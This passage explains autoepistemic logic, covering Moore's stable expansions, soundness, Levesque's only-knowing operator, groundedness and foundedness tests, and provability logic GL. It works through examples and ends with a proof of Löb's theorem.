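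Gödel's first incompleteness theorem concerns completeness in the sense of deciding every formula. If a consistent theory contains enough arithmetic, and a computer could list its axioms, then some arithmetical sentence is neither provable nor refutable in it. Adding that sentence as an axiom leaves another sentence undecided. The theorem does not apply to the agent with no opinion about its brother, because the agent's propositional language can't express arithmetic. The agent is undecided because it lacks information, and a single fact about its family would settle the question.

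## Belief sets that are both sound and complete

An agent that believes only what logic and introspection require is sound and semantically complete whatever its premises are. But if its only premise is p, it has no opinion about p and so ignores its premise. A stable expansion of a set of premises A, the kind of belief set that Moore thought an ideally rational agent might hold given A, must therefore also contain A.

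The stable expansions of A are exactly the solutions of the earlier equation T = Cn(A ∪ B(T)). Groundedness gives the inclusion T ⊆ Cn(A ∪ B(T)). The reverse inclusion holds because a stable T that contains A also contains B(T) and all propositional consequences of A ∪ B(T).

The equation is awkward to work with because it is circular. In 1983 Moore claimed that a certain pair of premises has two stable expansions, but he could offer only a plausibility argument. A year later he developed a second semantics, with finite models, to prove that such belief sets exist.

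### Belief sets as sets of worlds

The second semantics is the possible-worlds picture used earlier for Konolige's agent. A world is an assignment of truth values to the atoms. Let W be the set of worlds that an agent considers possible. Then LP is true when P is true in every world in W. The belief sets of such agents are exactly the stable ones. This is Moore's theorem, and it has a short proof.

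1. Start with any W. If some formulas are true throughout W, so are their propositional consequences. If P is true throughout W, then LP is true in every world, so the agent believes LP. If P is false somewhere in W, then ¬LP is true in every world, so the agent believes ¬LP. The belief set is therefore stable.
2. Start with any stable set T, and let W contain every world that makes all of T's objective formulas true. An objective formula is true throughout W exactly when it follows from those formulas, and so exactly when it is in T. T and the belief set given by W are then two stable sets with the same objective formulas, and by Theorem 2 they are identical.

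The set of all formulas corresponds to the empty W, since an agent that considers no world possible believes everything.

Now let D(W) be the set of worlds in which all the premises are true, with W deciding which L-formulas are true. D(W) may include worlds outside W, because the premises can hold in a world that the agent has ruled out. If there are finitely many atoms, the agent's beliefs are all true in exactly the worlds in W, so Moore's requirements translate as follows:

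- T is sound with respect to A if and only if D(W) ⊆ W.
- T contains A if and only if W ⊆ D(W).
- T is a stable expansion of A if and only if W = D(W).

An agent with a sound belief set rules out no world that its premises allow, and if it also believes the premises, it rules out every world that they exclude. *Fixpoint 3-valued semantics for autoepistemic logic* defines an autoepistemic model of the premises by the equation W = D(W).

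If the premises contain no L, D(W) is the same for every W, and there is exactly one stable expansion. If they do contain L, D(W) can depend on W, as it does with the premise p → Lp about the older brother. If W makes Lp true, D(W) contains both the world with a brother and the world without one. Setting W equal to this D(W) would make Lp false, so no solution makes Lp true. If W makes Lp false, D(W) contains only the world without a brother, and the set containing just that world is the only solution.

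### Two premises and sixteen belief sets

The earlier premises ¬Lp → q and ¬Lq → p are the ones that gave Moore trouble. Let p mean that Ann will lock up the office tonight and q that Bob will. The office manager assumes that Bob will lock up if she does not believe Ann will, and that Ann will lock up if she does not believe Bob will.

There are four worlds: 11, where both lock up, 10, where only Ann does, 01, where only Bob does, and 00, where neither does. The manager could consider any selection of them possible, which gives sixteen stable belief sets. To find D(W) we need to know only whether she believes p and whether she believes q:

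- If she believes both, neither premise applies, and D(W) contains all four worlds.
- If she believes only p, the second premise requires p to be true, and D(W) contains 11 and 10.
- If she believes only q, D(W) contains 11 and 01.
- If she believes neither, the premises require both to be true, and D(W) contains only 11.

| Worlds in W | Lp | Lq | Worlds in D(W) | Sound? | Contains the premises? |
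|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | true | true | 11, 10, 01, 00 | no | yes |
| 11 | true | true | 11, 10, 01, 00 | no | yes |
| 10 | true | false | 11, 10 | no | yes |
| 11, 10 | true | false | 11, 10 | **yes** | **yes** |
| 01 | false | true | 11, 01 | no | yes |
| 11, 01 | false | true | 11, 01 | **yes** | **yes** |
| 00 | false | false | 11 | no | no |
| 10, 01 | false | false | 11 | no | no |
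| 10, 00 | false | false | 11 | no | no |
| 01, 00 | false | false | 11 | no | no |
| 10, 01, 00 | false | false | 11 | no | no |
| 11, 00 | false | false | 11 | yes | no |
| 11, 10, 01 | false | false | 11 | yes | no |
| 11, 10, 00 | false | false | 11 | yes | no |
| 11, 01, 00 | false | false | 11 | yes | no |
| 11, 10, 01, 00 | false | false | 11 | yes | no |

Seven of the sixteen belief sets are sound, six contain the premises, and two meet both conditions. In one, the manager believes that Ann will lock up and has no opinion about Bob. In the other, she believes that Bob will lock up and has no opinion about Ann.

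In the other five sound belief sets, the manager does not accept her own premises. In the last row, for instance, she has no opinion about either employee. She has made no mistake, but she considers it possible that nobody locks up, and the premises are false in that world.

Suppose this manager tries to improve her beliefs by following the premises. She believes neither p nor q, so it follows from the premises that both are true, and she moves to the row where W contains only 11. There she believes both, so the premises no longer support either belief, and she returns to having no opinion. She can repeat this forever without reaching a stable expansion. To reach one, she has to settle on Ann or on Bob, and the premises give her no reason to prefer either.

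Listing every W quickly becomes impractical, since five atoms already give more than four billion sets of worlds. Creignou and colleagues describe a shortcut due to Niemelä that uses only the L-formulas in the premises. We guess which of them are true, add the guesses to the premises, and check that the result implies P for exactly those formulas LP that we guessed to be true. The manager's premises contain only Lp and Lq, so there are four guesses. The guess that both are true fails because the result implies neither p nor q, and the guess that both are false fails because the result implies both. The other two guesses succeed, and each corresponds to one stable expansion.

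Even with this shortcut, deciding whether propositional premises have a stable expansion is complete for the complexity class Σ₂ᵖ, so most computer scientists believe it is harder than deciding whether a propositional formula is satisfiable. For first-order premises, no algorithm can decide whether a stable expansion exists.

### Premises with no stable expansion

Carla's friends promise to throw her a party tonight if she does not believe there will be one, and promise nothing if she does. If p means that there will be a party, her premise is ¬Lp → p.

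If Carla does not believe there will be a party, her premise implies that there will be one, so she should believe it. If she does believe it, the premise does not apply and her belief has no support. D(W) contains only the world with a party when Lp is false, and both worlds when Lp is true. Neither set is a solution of W = D(W), so the premise has no stable expansion.

With one atom there are four stable belief sets. Only the set in which Carla has no opinion about the party is sound. In that set she does not accept her premise, because she does not expect a party and considers it possible that none takes place. The two stable sets that contain the premise also contain p, and both are unsound. Carla therefore cannot be sound and accept the premise while remaining an ideal reasoner.

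There is nothing contradictory about the promise itself. It is true if Carla does not expect a party and gets one, and her neighbour can believe it without any difficulty, since it concerns Carla's beliefs and not the neighbour's. Carla's own difficulty also disappears if she has other evidence. If somebody shows her the catering bill and she adds p to her premises, there is exactly one stable expansion, in which she believes in the party because of the bill. (Her original premise is also half of a propositional imitation of Gödel's sentence, which is important for the later comparison with arithmetic.)

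The earlier premises about the library also have no stable expansion, but for a different reason. An ideal agent with those premises must believe that it believes the library is open. To be consistent, it must then believe that the library is open, which is the belief that made it unsound.

According to Moore, such cases arise because L depends on the whole belief set. Each time the agent tries to complete its beliefs, it changes what L refers to, and sometimes no completion fits the meaning it gives L.

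### What an observer can know

If premises have exactly one stable expansion, its members are the natural candidates for the theorems of those premises. Moore gave two answers for the other cases. One takes the agent's point of view, from which there may be several alternative sets of theorems, or none. The manager will hold one of her two belief sets, and the logic does not determine which.

The alternative is to count as theorems only the formulas that belong to every stable expansion, or all formulas if there is no expansion. McDermott and Doyle had done this with their own fixed points. Moore interpreted the result as what an outside observer would know if told only the agent's premises and that the agent was ideally rational.

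An observer of the manager knows p ∨ q, because somebody locks up in every world that either expansion allows. The observer also knows Lp ∨ Lq, and knows that the manager does not believe both p and q, but can't tell whether she is relying on Ann or Bob.

When premises have at least two consistent stable expansions, the formulas shared by all the expansions are not a belief set that an ideal agent could hold. Any two of these consistent expansions differ, so one of them, T₁, contains a formula P that the other lacks, and P is not among the shared formulas. If the shared formulas formed a stable set, they would have to include ¬LP, and T₁ would contain ¬LP too. But T₁ contains P and therefore LP, so it would be inconsistent, which contradicts the assumption that it is consistent.

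Each of the manager's expansions is sound and semantically complete, but the formulas they share would be neither if they were somebody's own beliefs. The shared formulas include Lp ∨ Lq but neither p nor q, so a person who believed exactly these formulas would think that she had an opinion about Ann or about Bob when she had neither. Her beliefs would also be unsound because, given that she believes neither p nor q, the premises are true in world 11 but Lp ∨ Lq is false there. The observer avoids this problem because the observer's L refers to the manager's beliefs.

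If there is no stable expansion, the observer's theory is inconsistent. This seems right for Carla, since an observer who thinks she is ideally rational and has only that one premise believes something impossible.

It can be expensive to compute what all the expansions share, and *Fixpoint 3-valued semantics for autoepistemic logic* offers an approximation that works from both sides. It keeps a list of worlds that must be in W and a list of worlds that might be, and it refines both lists step by step. For the premise about the brother, the process runs as follows:

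1. At first, every world might be in W and none has to be, so the truth of Lp is open. The world without a brother satisfies p → Lp whether or not Lp is true, so it must be in W.
2. W now contains a world where p is false, so Lp is false. The world with a brother violates the premise and drops out.

Both lists now contain only the world without a brother, which proves that this is the only consistent stable expansion. The steps required no guessing and resemble the way a person might reason.

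For the manager's premises, the process puts 11 in W at the first step and then stops, because Lp and Lq are both still undecided. The result correctly shows that no stable expansion rules out 11, but it does not establish p ∨ q, which both expansions contain.

### Saying that these are all one's beliefs

Moore's definitions describe the agent from outside. His language has no formula that means "my beliefs are sound with respect to these premises" or "this is all I believe". Hector Levesque (1990) supplied formulas for both in *All I know*, although he was not writing about soundness. In an abridged report of the work, he objected that existing approaches to nonmonotonic reasoning needed new definitions that apply to whole sets of sentences, and he wanted to capture some of the same reasoning with the ordinary notions of satisfiability, validity and implication.

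Halpern and Lakemeyer, in *Multi-Agent Only Knowing*, restate his definitions in terms of W:

- LP is true when P is true in every world in W.
- NP is true when P is true in every world outside W, while W still decides the truth of any L-formulas inside P.
- OP is short for LP ∧ N¬P, and means that P is all the agent believes, or "only knows".

Suppose A is finite, and let α be the conjunction of its members. Then N¬α means that α is false in every world outside W, which is equivalent to D(W) ⊆ W. So N¬α is true exactly when the agent's beliefs are sound with respect to A. Similarly, Lα corresponds to W ⊆ D(W), and Oα to W = D(W). Halpern and Lakemeyer read N¬α as "the agent believes at most α", which is also a good informal description of soundness.

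The earlier examples now become ordinary valid formulas. O(p → Lp) → L¬p means that if all I believe is that I would know if I had an older brother, then I believe I have none. For the manager, Oα implies that she believes exactly one of p and q, which is what the observer knew. Carla's case becomes ¬O(¬Lp → p), which means that nobody can believe her premise and nothing more. Implication is monotonic, as in standard logic. The nonmonotonic behaviour comes from O, because an agent that knows only p ∧ q knows more than just p.

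An agent that has N in its language can also judge whether its beliefs are sound. The truth of N¬α depends only on W, so it is the same in every world. The agent therefore believes N¬α if it is true and ¬N¬α if it is false. This means a consistent agent is always right about whether its beliefs are sound with respect to a given α.

This does not make the agent sound. Konolige's agent believes p on the premise p ∨ q, so N¬(p ∨ q) is false for it. The agent also believes that it has ruled out a world that its premise allows. This belief is consistent with its belief in p, and the logic does not require the agent to give up p.

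Levesque's method applies only to finite sets of premises, because α has to be a single formula. With infinitely many atoms, W can also contain more information than the agent's beliefs do. Suppose W contains every world except one. Any objective formula that is false in the missing world is also false in some other world that gives the formula's finitely many atoms the same values. The agent therefore has the same L-beliefs as an agent that considers every world possible. But if α is a tautology, N¬α is true of the second agent and false of the first, although their beliefs are equally sound.

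Levesque dealt with this by considering only maximal sets of worlds, which cannot gain a world without changing what the agent believes. For these sets, N¬α again matches soundness. Halpern and Lakemeyer proved that the restriction does not change which formulas are valid.

Levesque's propositional axioms in *All I know* are complete if there are infinitely many atoms, but if there are only finitely many, they do not prove every valid formula. For example, if p is the only atom, there is just one world where p is true. If an agent considers that world possible, p is false in every world the agent does not consider possible. The formula ¬L¬p → N¬p is therefore valid, but the axioms do not prove it. Halpern and Lakemeyer give a replacement axiom for each finite set of atoms.

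They also found that the axioms remain correct even if N covers some worlds inside W, as long as every world falls under L or N. On this looser reading, N¬α still guarantees soundness, since any world where α is true must fall outside N and so belong to W. But a sound agent may now fail to satisfy N¬α, because α may be true in a world that L and N both cover.

The first-order version's axioms are incomplete, and no computer program can always tell whether a formula is one of them, because one schema applies only when a certain formula is consistent. In the propositional case, reasoning about only knowing is no easier than reasoning in Moore's logic, since Rosati placed both at the same level of complexity.

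## Believing that one's own beliefs are true

A consistent agent can use Levesque's operator N to tell whether its beliefs are sound, but sound beliefs may still be false. To trust itself completely, it would also have to accept the reflection schema LP → P ("if I believe P, then P") for every formula P.

Every ideal agent accepts all of them. Let T be any stable belief set and P any formula.

- If P is in T, then LP → P follows from P by propositional logic.
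- If P is not in T, then ¬LP is in T, and LP → P follows from ¬LP.

In both cases T contains LP → P, because T is closed under propositional consequence. T then also contains L(LP → P), so the agent believes that it trusts itself about P. By contrast, Löb's theorem implies that Peano arithmetic proves □P → P only for formulas P that it already proves.

Let ⊥ stand for a contradiction such as p ∧ ¬p. The instance L⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬L⊥, which means "I do not believe a contradiction". A consistent agent is right about this, because ⊥ is not in its belief set. The agent that believes everything also believes ¬L⊥, but it is wrong. So an agent's belief in its own consistency is no evidence that it is consistent.

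The other instances are no better evidence. Konolige's agent believes p although its only premise is p ∨ q. If only q is true, then Lp → p is false, but the agent still believes it. Whenever an ideal agent believes a false P, it also falsely believes LP → P.

The agent can also combine these formulas, so for any finite list of its beliefs, it believes that everything on the list is true. Human authors often lack this confidence, as in the preface paradox, where a writer believes each claim in a book but expects the book to contain a mistake.

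This self-trust adds nothing to what the agent believes about the world. The agent can derive P from LP → P only if it also has LP, and a consistent stable set contains LP only if it already contains P. Moore explains that an agent usually derives LP → P either from ¬LP, in which case it does not believe P, or from P, in which case P needs some other justification.

### The same formula as a premise

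The situation changes if the agent assumes Lp → p instead of deriving it. Let this be the only premise and p the only atom. The agent could consider four sets of worlds possible:

| Worlds the agent considers possible | Lp | Worlds where the premise is true | Stable expansion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | true | p true | no |
| p true | true | p true | **yes** |
| p false | false | both | no |
| both | false | both | **yes** |

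There are two stable expansions. In one, the agent has no opinion about p. In the other, it believes p, and its only support for p is the premise together with the fact that it believes p. Moore comments that it is as if the agent could acquire the belief first and justify it later.

Both expansions are sound. If the agent believes p, the premise is true exactly when p is, so assuming the premise amounts to assuming p. If the agent does not believe p, the premise is true whether or not p is, so the agent has assumed nothing. Soundness requires that the beliefs be true whenever the premises are, so the agent that believes p satisfies it by in effect assuming p.

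Like every ideal agent, an agent with no premises believes Lp → p. But its only stable expansion does not contain p, because the agent derives Lp → p from ¬Lp.

Adding instances of the schema to the premises never removes a stable expansion, because each expansion already contains the new premises, and what follows from the old premises still follows from the larger set. But it can create new expansions, as Moore's example of the older brother shows. Suppose Moore adds Lp → p, "if I believe that I have an older brother, I have one", to his original premise p → Lp. He can still conclude that he has no older brother. But he could now instead believe that he has one, since Lp is then true and the new premise gives p. Each premise sounds reasonable for somebody who knows his family well, but together they no longer settle whether he has an older brother.

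Suppose that the agent adds every formula of the form LP → P to its premises A. Let R be the set of these formulas, and let T be any stable set that contains A.

1. T contains R, as every stable set does.
2. For each P in T, the formula LP is in B(T), the facts about T's contents. P follows from LP and the premise LP → P, so T is grounded in A ∪ R.
3. T is therefore a stable expansion of A ∪ R.

Once the agent adds R, groundedness no longer excludes anything. In the earlier example with the premise p ∨ q, only one of the seven consistent stable sets that contain the premise was sound. With R, all seven are sound, and so is the set of all formulas. The agent remains sound whichever worlds it rules out, because it has assumed that it never rules out the actual world.

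### How the schema made a nonmonotonic logic monotonic

Moore wrote that an agent who assumes he is infallible "is liable to believe anything". He was explaining why McDermott's 1982 logic failed when based on S5.

McDermott defined an acceptable belief set, or fixed point, as everything that follows from the premises and ¬LP for each P outside the set. Derivations could use the axioms of a modal logic and a rule for inferring LP from P. McDermott required the agent to derive P before concluding LP, whereas Moore let it assume LP for each P that it believed. Moore therefore thought that L in McDermott's logic meant something closer to "justified belief".

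This order normally protects the agent from circular support. If the only premise is Lp → p and the logic has no further modal axioms, no fixed point contains p, because the agent cannot reach Lp before p. In S5 the protection fails. S5 includes both the reflection schema and the schema ¬LP → L¬LP, "if I do not believe P, I believe that I do not believe it". Take any consistent stable set T that contains the premises and p:

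1. T contains Lp, so it does not contain ¬Lp.
2. Since ¬Lp is outside T, the agent may assume ¬L¬Lp.
3. The schema ¬LP → L¬LP is equivalent to ¬L¬LP → LP, which gives Lp.
4. The reflection schema gives p.

The agent has derived p only from not disbelieving that it believes p. The same derivation works for every formula in T, so every consistent stable set that contains the premises is a fixed point. The theorems of the nonmonotonic logic are the formulas common to all the fixed points, and these are the formulas that ordinary S5 already derives from the premises.

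For example, it cannot reproduce the inference about the older brother. The premise p → Lp has one fixed point in which Moore believes he has a brother and another in which he believes he has none. An observer who knows only the premise can't tell which he believes. Ordinary S5 does not derive ¬p from the premise either.

Moore's conclusion that an observer could learn nothing about what such an agent does not believe is slightly too strong. If ¬p is a premise, the observer knows that a consistent agent does not believe p. But ordinary S5 also derives ¬Lp from ¬p, so this exception does not show that the nonmonotonic logic is stronger than ordinary S5.

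McDermott suggested retreating to S4, which lacks the schema ¬LP → L¬LP. Moore thought this was the wrong schema to remove, because an ideal agent knows what it does not believe but can be wrong about the world. He recommended dropping LP → P instead and keeping the rest of S5. Shvarts (1990) showed that Moore's own logic can be built on KD45, which also lacks LP → P, according to *Non-Monotonic S4F Standpoint Logic (Extended Version with Proofs)* (2025).

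The schema would be appropriate if L meant "I know", since nobody can know something false. Moore pointed out that the logic would then have no reason to be nonmonotonic. A person who falsely believes P will usually think he knows P, so he can't reliably tell what he does not know. But he can tell what he does not believe, and autoepistemic inferences start from that lack of belief.

### The broken copier

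The full schema is an extreme assumption, but Konolige gives an example in which one instance of it looks like a sensible fix. Let p mean that the copier repairman has arrived and q that the copier works. An office worker believes that the copier is broken (¬q). She also believes that if she does not know that the repairman has arrived, the copier must be working (¬Lp → q).

These premises have no stable expansion. If she does not believe that the repairman has arrived, they contradict each other. If she does believe it, they are true whenever the copier is broken, whether or not he has arrived, so they do not support her belief.

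Konolige suggests adding the premise Lp → p, so that she has confidence in her own beliefs. There is now exactly one stable expansion. From ¬q and ¬Lp → q she infers Lp. From Lp and the new premise she infers p, so she believes the repairman has arrived, although nobody has seen him.

The belief p follows from the three premises by ordinary propositional logic, without help from B(T), so her reasoning is not circular in the way that the belief in a brother was. The trouble is that she infers from the broken copier that she must believe p, and then trusts that belief before she has any reason to hold it. If she has no evidence that the repairman has come, the natural response is to give up the rule ¬Lp → q, which is false because the copier is broken and she does not believe he is there.

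Carla, whose friends promised her a party if she did not expect one, could escape her difficulty in the same way. Her premise was ¬Lp → p. If she adds Lp → p, then p follows whether or not she believes it, and she can confidently expect a party. However, her friends did not promise her a party if she expected one, so their promise does not support the added premise.

Konolige concedes that a designer might not want an agent to reason like the office worker. His main point is that Lp → p is a claim about how her beliefs relate to the world, and so it has the same status as her rule about the copier. He calls such premises "nonlogical". He sorts the standard modal schemata as follows:

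| Schema | Formula | Meaning | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | L(P → Q) → (LP → LQ) | I draw the consequences of my beliefs | principle of introspection |
| 4 | LP → LLP | I know what I believe | principle of introspection |
| 5 | ¬LP → L¬LP | I know what I do not believe | principle of introspection |
| D | LP → ¬L¬P | I never believe both P and ¬P | true only of consistent agents |
| T | LP → P | What I believe is true | claim about the world |

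K, 4 and 5 restate the stability conditions, so they are true in every autoepistemic interpretation of a stable set. Moore proved that adding such formulas to an agent's premises does not change its stable expansions.

D is safe as a conclusion, but an agent that takes it as a premise, and so assumes its own consistency, can strangely be inconsistent and still count as sound. If the agent's only premise is ¬L⊥, "I do not believe a contradiction", one stable expansion is the belief set it would have with no premises. The other is the inconsistent set of all formulas, as with the earlier premise ¬Lp.

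### Requiring the support to come first

Moore's definition permits the belief in a brother because a derivation of p may use the fact Lp. Several authors have proposed stricter tests. Belief sets that pass the tests discussed next are still stable, so the agent believes every instance of LP → P. The tests restrict only the beliefs it may base on those instances.

Konolige lets the agent assume only that it lacks certain beliefs about the world, namely ¬LP for each objective P outside its belief set. It must derive everything else from these assumptions and its premises, and it may infer LP only after deriving P. He calls the resulting belief sets ideally grounded. If the only premise is Lp → p, the agent never derives p and believes neither p nor ¬p.

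The restriction also prevents the collapse of S5. McDermott's agent could assume ¬L¬Lp, but Konolige's agent cannot, because ¬Lp contains an L. Konolige reports a result by Tiomkin and Kaminski that the version based on S5 always has an acceptable belief set and does not reduce to ordinary S5. So an agent may assume it is infallible without being free to believe whatever it likes, as long as it cannot also assume that it has beliefs.

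An apparently simpler test is to choose belief sets that claim as little as possible. A stable expansion is moderately grounded if no stable set containing the premises has strictly fewer objective beliefs. When Lp → p is the only premise, this test also leaves only the agent with no opinion about p. But it does not help with the brother example. If the premises are p → Lp and Lp → p, an agent with no opinion about p violates the first premise, because it considers it possible that it has a brother without believing that it does. The remaining consistent agents believe either p or ¬p. Neither has fewer objective beliefs than the other, so both are moderately grounded.

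Konolige showed that ideal groundedness becomes moderate groundedness when the agent may use all the rules of KD45. He saw no practical difference between using KD45 and using his weakest system, which has only propositional logic and the step from P to LP, but the two give different results on the brother premises. In KD45 the agent can start from ¬L¬p, "I do not believe that I have no brother", and use p → Lp to reach Lp. The second premise then gives p. In the weakest system the agent can't reach Lp, so it never comes to believe that it has a brother.

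None of these tests excludes the office worker's belief about the repairman, since it follows directly from her premises. A third test, strong groundedness, does exclude it. It treats ¬Lp → q as a rule for inferring q and forbids using the rule backwards to infer Lp from ¬q. Konolige relates strongly grounded belief sets to those of default logic, another formalism for nonmonotonic reasoning. However, the results depend on how the premises are written, so two logically equivalent sets of premises can support different beliefs. The agent also loses some harmless reasoning by cases. For example, it can no longer infer p from Lp → p and ¬Lp → p, although either Lp or ¬Lp must hold.

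### Derivable, or merely believed?

Denecker and colleagues argue that the restriction on circular support comes from the meaning of L. They prefer to read LP as "P is a theorem". Lp → p then means "if p is derivable from these premises, then p", which can never produce p by itself. They compare it with "This sentence is true", which we can consistently call either true or false. This may leave the matter open for a claim about truth, but for a claim about derivability they think it is clear that p is not a theorem, because nothing in the premises yields it.

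One of their examples shows how a belief can persist after the original reason for it is gone. Its premises are P, ¬LP → Q and LQ → Q. Suppose that P means Dana is coming to dinner and Q means Eli is coming. The host knows that Dana is coming, assumes that Eli is coming if he does not believe Dana is, and trusts that if he believes Eli is coming, then Eli is. If he starts with no beliefs and applies all the premises at once, he infers both P and Q. At the next step he believes that Dana is coming, so his original reason for expecting Eli is gone. But he now also believes that Eli is coming, and LQ → Q lets him keep that belief. Moore's definition accepts this belief set as well as the one in which the host has no opinion about Eli.

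Denecker and colleagues exclude the first belief set by trying to rebuild each candidate from scratch. They take for granted what the agent does not believe, start with no positive beliefs, and apply the premises step by step. They call the candidate a stable extension if this process recovers all its beliefs. The host's belief set is a stable extension only if he has no opinion about Eli, because the process never produces Q.

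The results for the earlier examples are encouraging. The office manager who relied on either Ann or Bob keeps both of her belief sets, since her belief that Ann will lock up depends on her not believing that Bob will. Moore with the added premise Lp → p can once again conclude only that he has no brother. The office worker with the copier has no acceptable belief set, with or without the extra premise, which seems better than believing in a repairman without grounds.

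Denecker and colleagues allow self-supporting beliefs in some cases. In their account of the placebo effect, a patient's belief that he is getting better may make him optimistic, and his optimism may make him better. They give this and a scientist whose self-confidence improves her work as examples where Moore's definition may be suitable.

The patient example is important because his Lp → p can be true, and he can have evidence for it. Medical trials could show that patients who expect to recover do recover. If he believes that he is getting better, he is right, so a logic that prohibited the belief would prohibit a true one. But he has no evidence that favours believing over not believing, since both belief sets are sound. Someone who believes he has a brother is in a worse position, because believing it does not make it true. His only reason to accept Lp → p is confidence in his own accuracy,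 and that confidence is what is in question.

### Foundedness in logic programs

The same problem arose in logic programming, independently of Moore's agents. In answer set programming, a program consists of if–then rules, and its solutions are sets of facts that the rules support. In 1991 Gelfond proposed an extension called epistemic specifications, in which a rule can also depend on whether something is true in all the solutions. The operator K expresses this condition and corresponds to L. A collection of solutions that fits the rules is called a world view.

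Fandinno, Faber and Gelfond (2021) recall in *Thirty years of Epistemic Specifications* that Teodor Przymusinski was the first to notice unintended results from the definition of world views. The rule "p if Kp" has one world view without p and another with p. The second violates the principle that a rational agent should believe only what it is forced to believe. Gelfond tried for some years to repair the definition, gave up, and returned to the problem in 2011.

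Fandinno and colleagues admit that programmers are unlikely to write "p if Kp", but more useful rules can have the same effect. Their example, a property that spreads along the connections in a graph, applies equally well to a rumour. Suppose that if we believe X has heard the rumour, and X talks to Y, then Y has heard it. Faye has heard it and talks to Gus, while Hana and Ivan talk only to each other. We should conclude that Gus has heard the rumour. Under Gelfond's original definition, we may also believe that Hana and Ivan each heard it from the other.

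Many of the later proposals were tested on small examples like these. Cabalar, Fandinno and Fariñas del Cerro (2020), in *Autoepistemic Answer Set Programming*, complained that nobody had formally defined the fault they were all trying to remove. Their definition adapts the idea of an unfounded set. Roughly, a group of believed facts is unfounded if every rule that could support one of them fails in at least one of these ways:

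- Its conditions are not satisfied.
- It relies on another fact in the group, either directly or through K.
- It offers a choice of conclusions, and a true conclusion outside the part being tested already satisfies it.

A world view is founded if it contains no unfounded group. Hana and Ivan form an unfounded group, because the only support for each is our belief about the other.

Cabalar and colleagues also showed that it isn't enough to choose the world view with the least knowledge. Their program has the rules "a or b", "a if Kb" and "b if Ka". One world view contains two solutions, one with only a and one with only b. The other has a single solution containing both, in which a and b support each other. Minimising knowledge selects the first. But if we add a constraint that rejects any world view without Ka, only the second remains. It is then minimal because there is no other world view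 to compare it with, even though its support for a and b is still circular.

"Founded World Views with Autoepistemic Equilibrium Logic" gives counterexamples in which the earlier semantics it examines accept beliefs supported only by themselves. It proposes a logic that combines Moore's autoepistemic logic with a logical account of answer sets. A world view is founded if it contains no such self-supported beliefs, and the paper proves that the new logic's world views are exactly the founded ones among those that Gelfond's original definition accepts.

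Shen and Eiter (2025), in *Refining Gelfond's Rationality Principle*, argue that foundedness is too strict because it can exclude solutions that we should expect. One of their programs has the rules "a or b" and "a or c", and constraints that reject any solution that doesn't contain both a and c. They reason that we can choose a from the first rule and c from the second, which gives the solution {a, c}. Foundedness rejects this solution because a alone satisfies both rules, so neither rule supports c. The constraints can't support c either, since they can only reject solutions.

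Shen and Eiter instead propose a condition called well-supportedness, which still excludes circular support. A solution meets it if we can arrange the solution's facts in levels so that each fact follows by some rule from facts at lower levels. Shen and Eiter disagree with the defenders of foundedness about whether a rule with alternatives can support c when a is already true.

The solution looks reasonable if we read "a or c" as an instruction to choose, but if we read it as evidence, it's harder to see why a reasoner who already accepts a should also accept c. This disagreement doesn't arise in Moore's logic, where a premise that excludes every world without c is equivalent to c. An agent with that premise needs no further support for believing c.

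## What provability logic does not prove about itself

An ideal agent in Moore's sense believes LP → P for every formula P. For each sentence P, Peano arithmetic (PA) can express the corresponding claim that if PA proves P, then P, but it proves this claim only when it already proves P. Provability logic is the study of what such a theory can prove about its own provability.

### Provability as a formula of arithmetic

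PA is a theory about numbers, so it can express claims about proofs only by coding them as numbers. Gödel assigned a number to every sentence and every proof. A finite calculation can then settle whether the number x codes a correct proof of the sentence with number y. The sentence □P, read as "P is provable", means "some number codes a proof of P from the axioms of PA". It is an ordinary sentence of arithmetic, which PA may or may not prove.

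Löb isolated three facts about □ in 1955, improving on more complicated conditions that Hilbert and Bernays had used in 1939. Logicians call them the derivability conditions:

1. If PA proves P, then PA proves □P.
2. PA proves □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q).
3. PA proves □P → □□P.

The first condition holds because any proof of P has a code, and PA can do the calculation that checks it. The second holds because a proof of P → Q and a proof of P combine into a proof of Q, and PA can prove that this always works. The third holds because PA can carry out the reasoning behind the first.

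The modal logic GL, named after Gödel and Löb, keeps □ and leaves out the numbers. Its formulas contain atoms, the usual connectives, the contradiction ⊥ and □. Its axioms are:

- all propositional tautologies
- □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q)
- Löb's axiom, □(□P → P) → □P

GL has two rules. Modus ponens gives Q from P and P → Q, and necessitation gives □P once P is a theorem.

The third derivability condition is not among the axioms because GL can derive it. Let B be P ∧ □P. Since □B implies □P, GL proves P → (□B → B). By necessitation and the second axiom, it also proves □P → □(□B → B), and Löb's axiom then gives □P → □B. Since B includes □P, □B implies □□P, so GL proves □P → □□P.

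We can translate a modal formula into arithmetic by replacing each atom with a sentence of arithmetic and reading □ as provability in PA. Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that GL proves a modal formula if and only if PA proves every such translation of it. GL therefore captures exactly what PA can prove, in propositional terms, about its own provability. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (Saitou and Noguchi, 2026) describes a computer-checked proof of Solovay's theorem in the proof assistant Lean 4.

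According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, the theorem holds for PA and for any other theory that has a reasonably simple list of axioms and a modest amount of induction, proves that powers of 2 always exist, and proves no false sentence of the form "some number has this property", where a bounded calculation can check the property. Many theories of very different strength therefore have the same provability logic. A computer can decide whether any given formula is a theorem of GL, although no computer can do this for PA.

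### Löb's theorem

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. It seems obvious that if PA proves the conjecture, then the conjecture is true. But Löb's theorem implies that PA can prove this conditional only if it can prove the conjecture itself.

In general, if PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P. The proof uses Gödel's diagonal lemma, which provides sentences that refer to themselves through their code numbers. Here it provides a sentence ψ that is provably equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then P". Suppose that PA proves □P → P. Then PA proves every line of this table:

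| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ψ ↔ (□ψ → P) | diagonal lemma |
| 2 | ψ → (□ψ → P) | line 1 |
| 3 | □(ψ → (□ψ → P)) | line 2, condition 1 |
| 4 | □ψ → □(□ψ → P) | line 3, condition 2 |
| 5 | □(□ψ → P) → (□□ψ → □P) | condition 2 |
| 6 | □ψ → (□□ψ → □P) | lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □ψ → □□ψ | condition 3 |
| 8 | □ψ → □P | lines 6 and 7 |
| 9 | □P → P | the assumption |
| 10 | □ψ → P | lines 8 and 9 |
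| 11 | ψ | lines 1 and 10 |
| 12 | □ψ | line 11, condition 1 |
| 13 | P | lines 10 and 12 |

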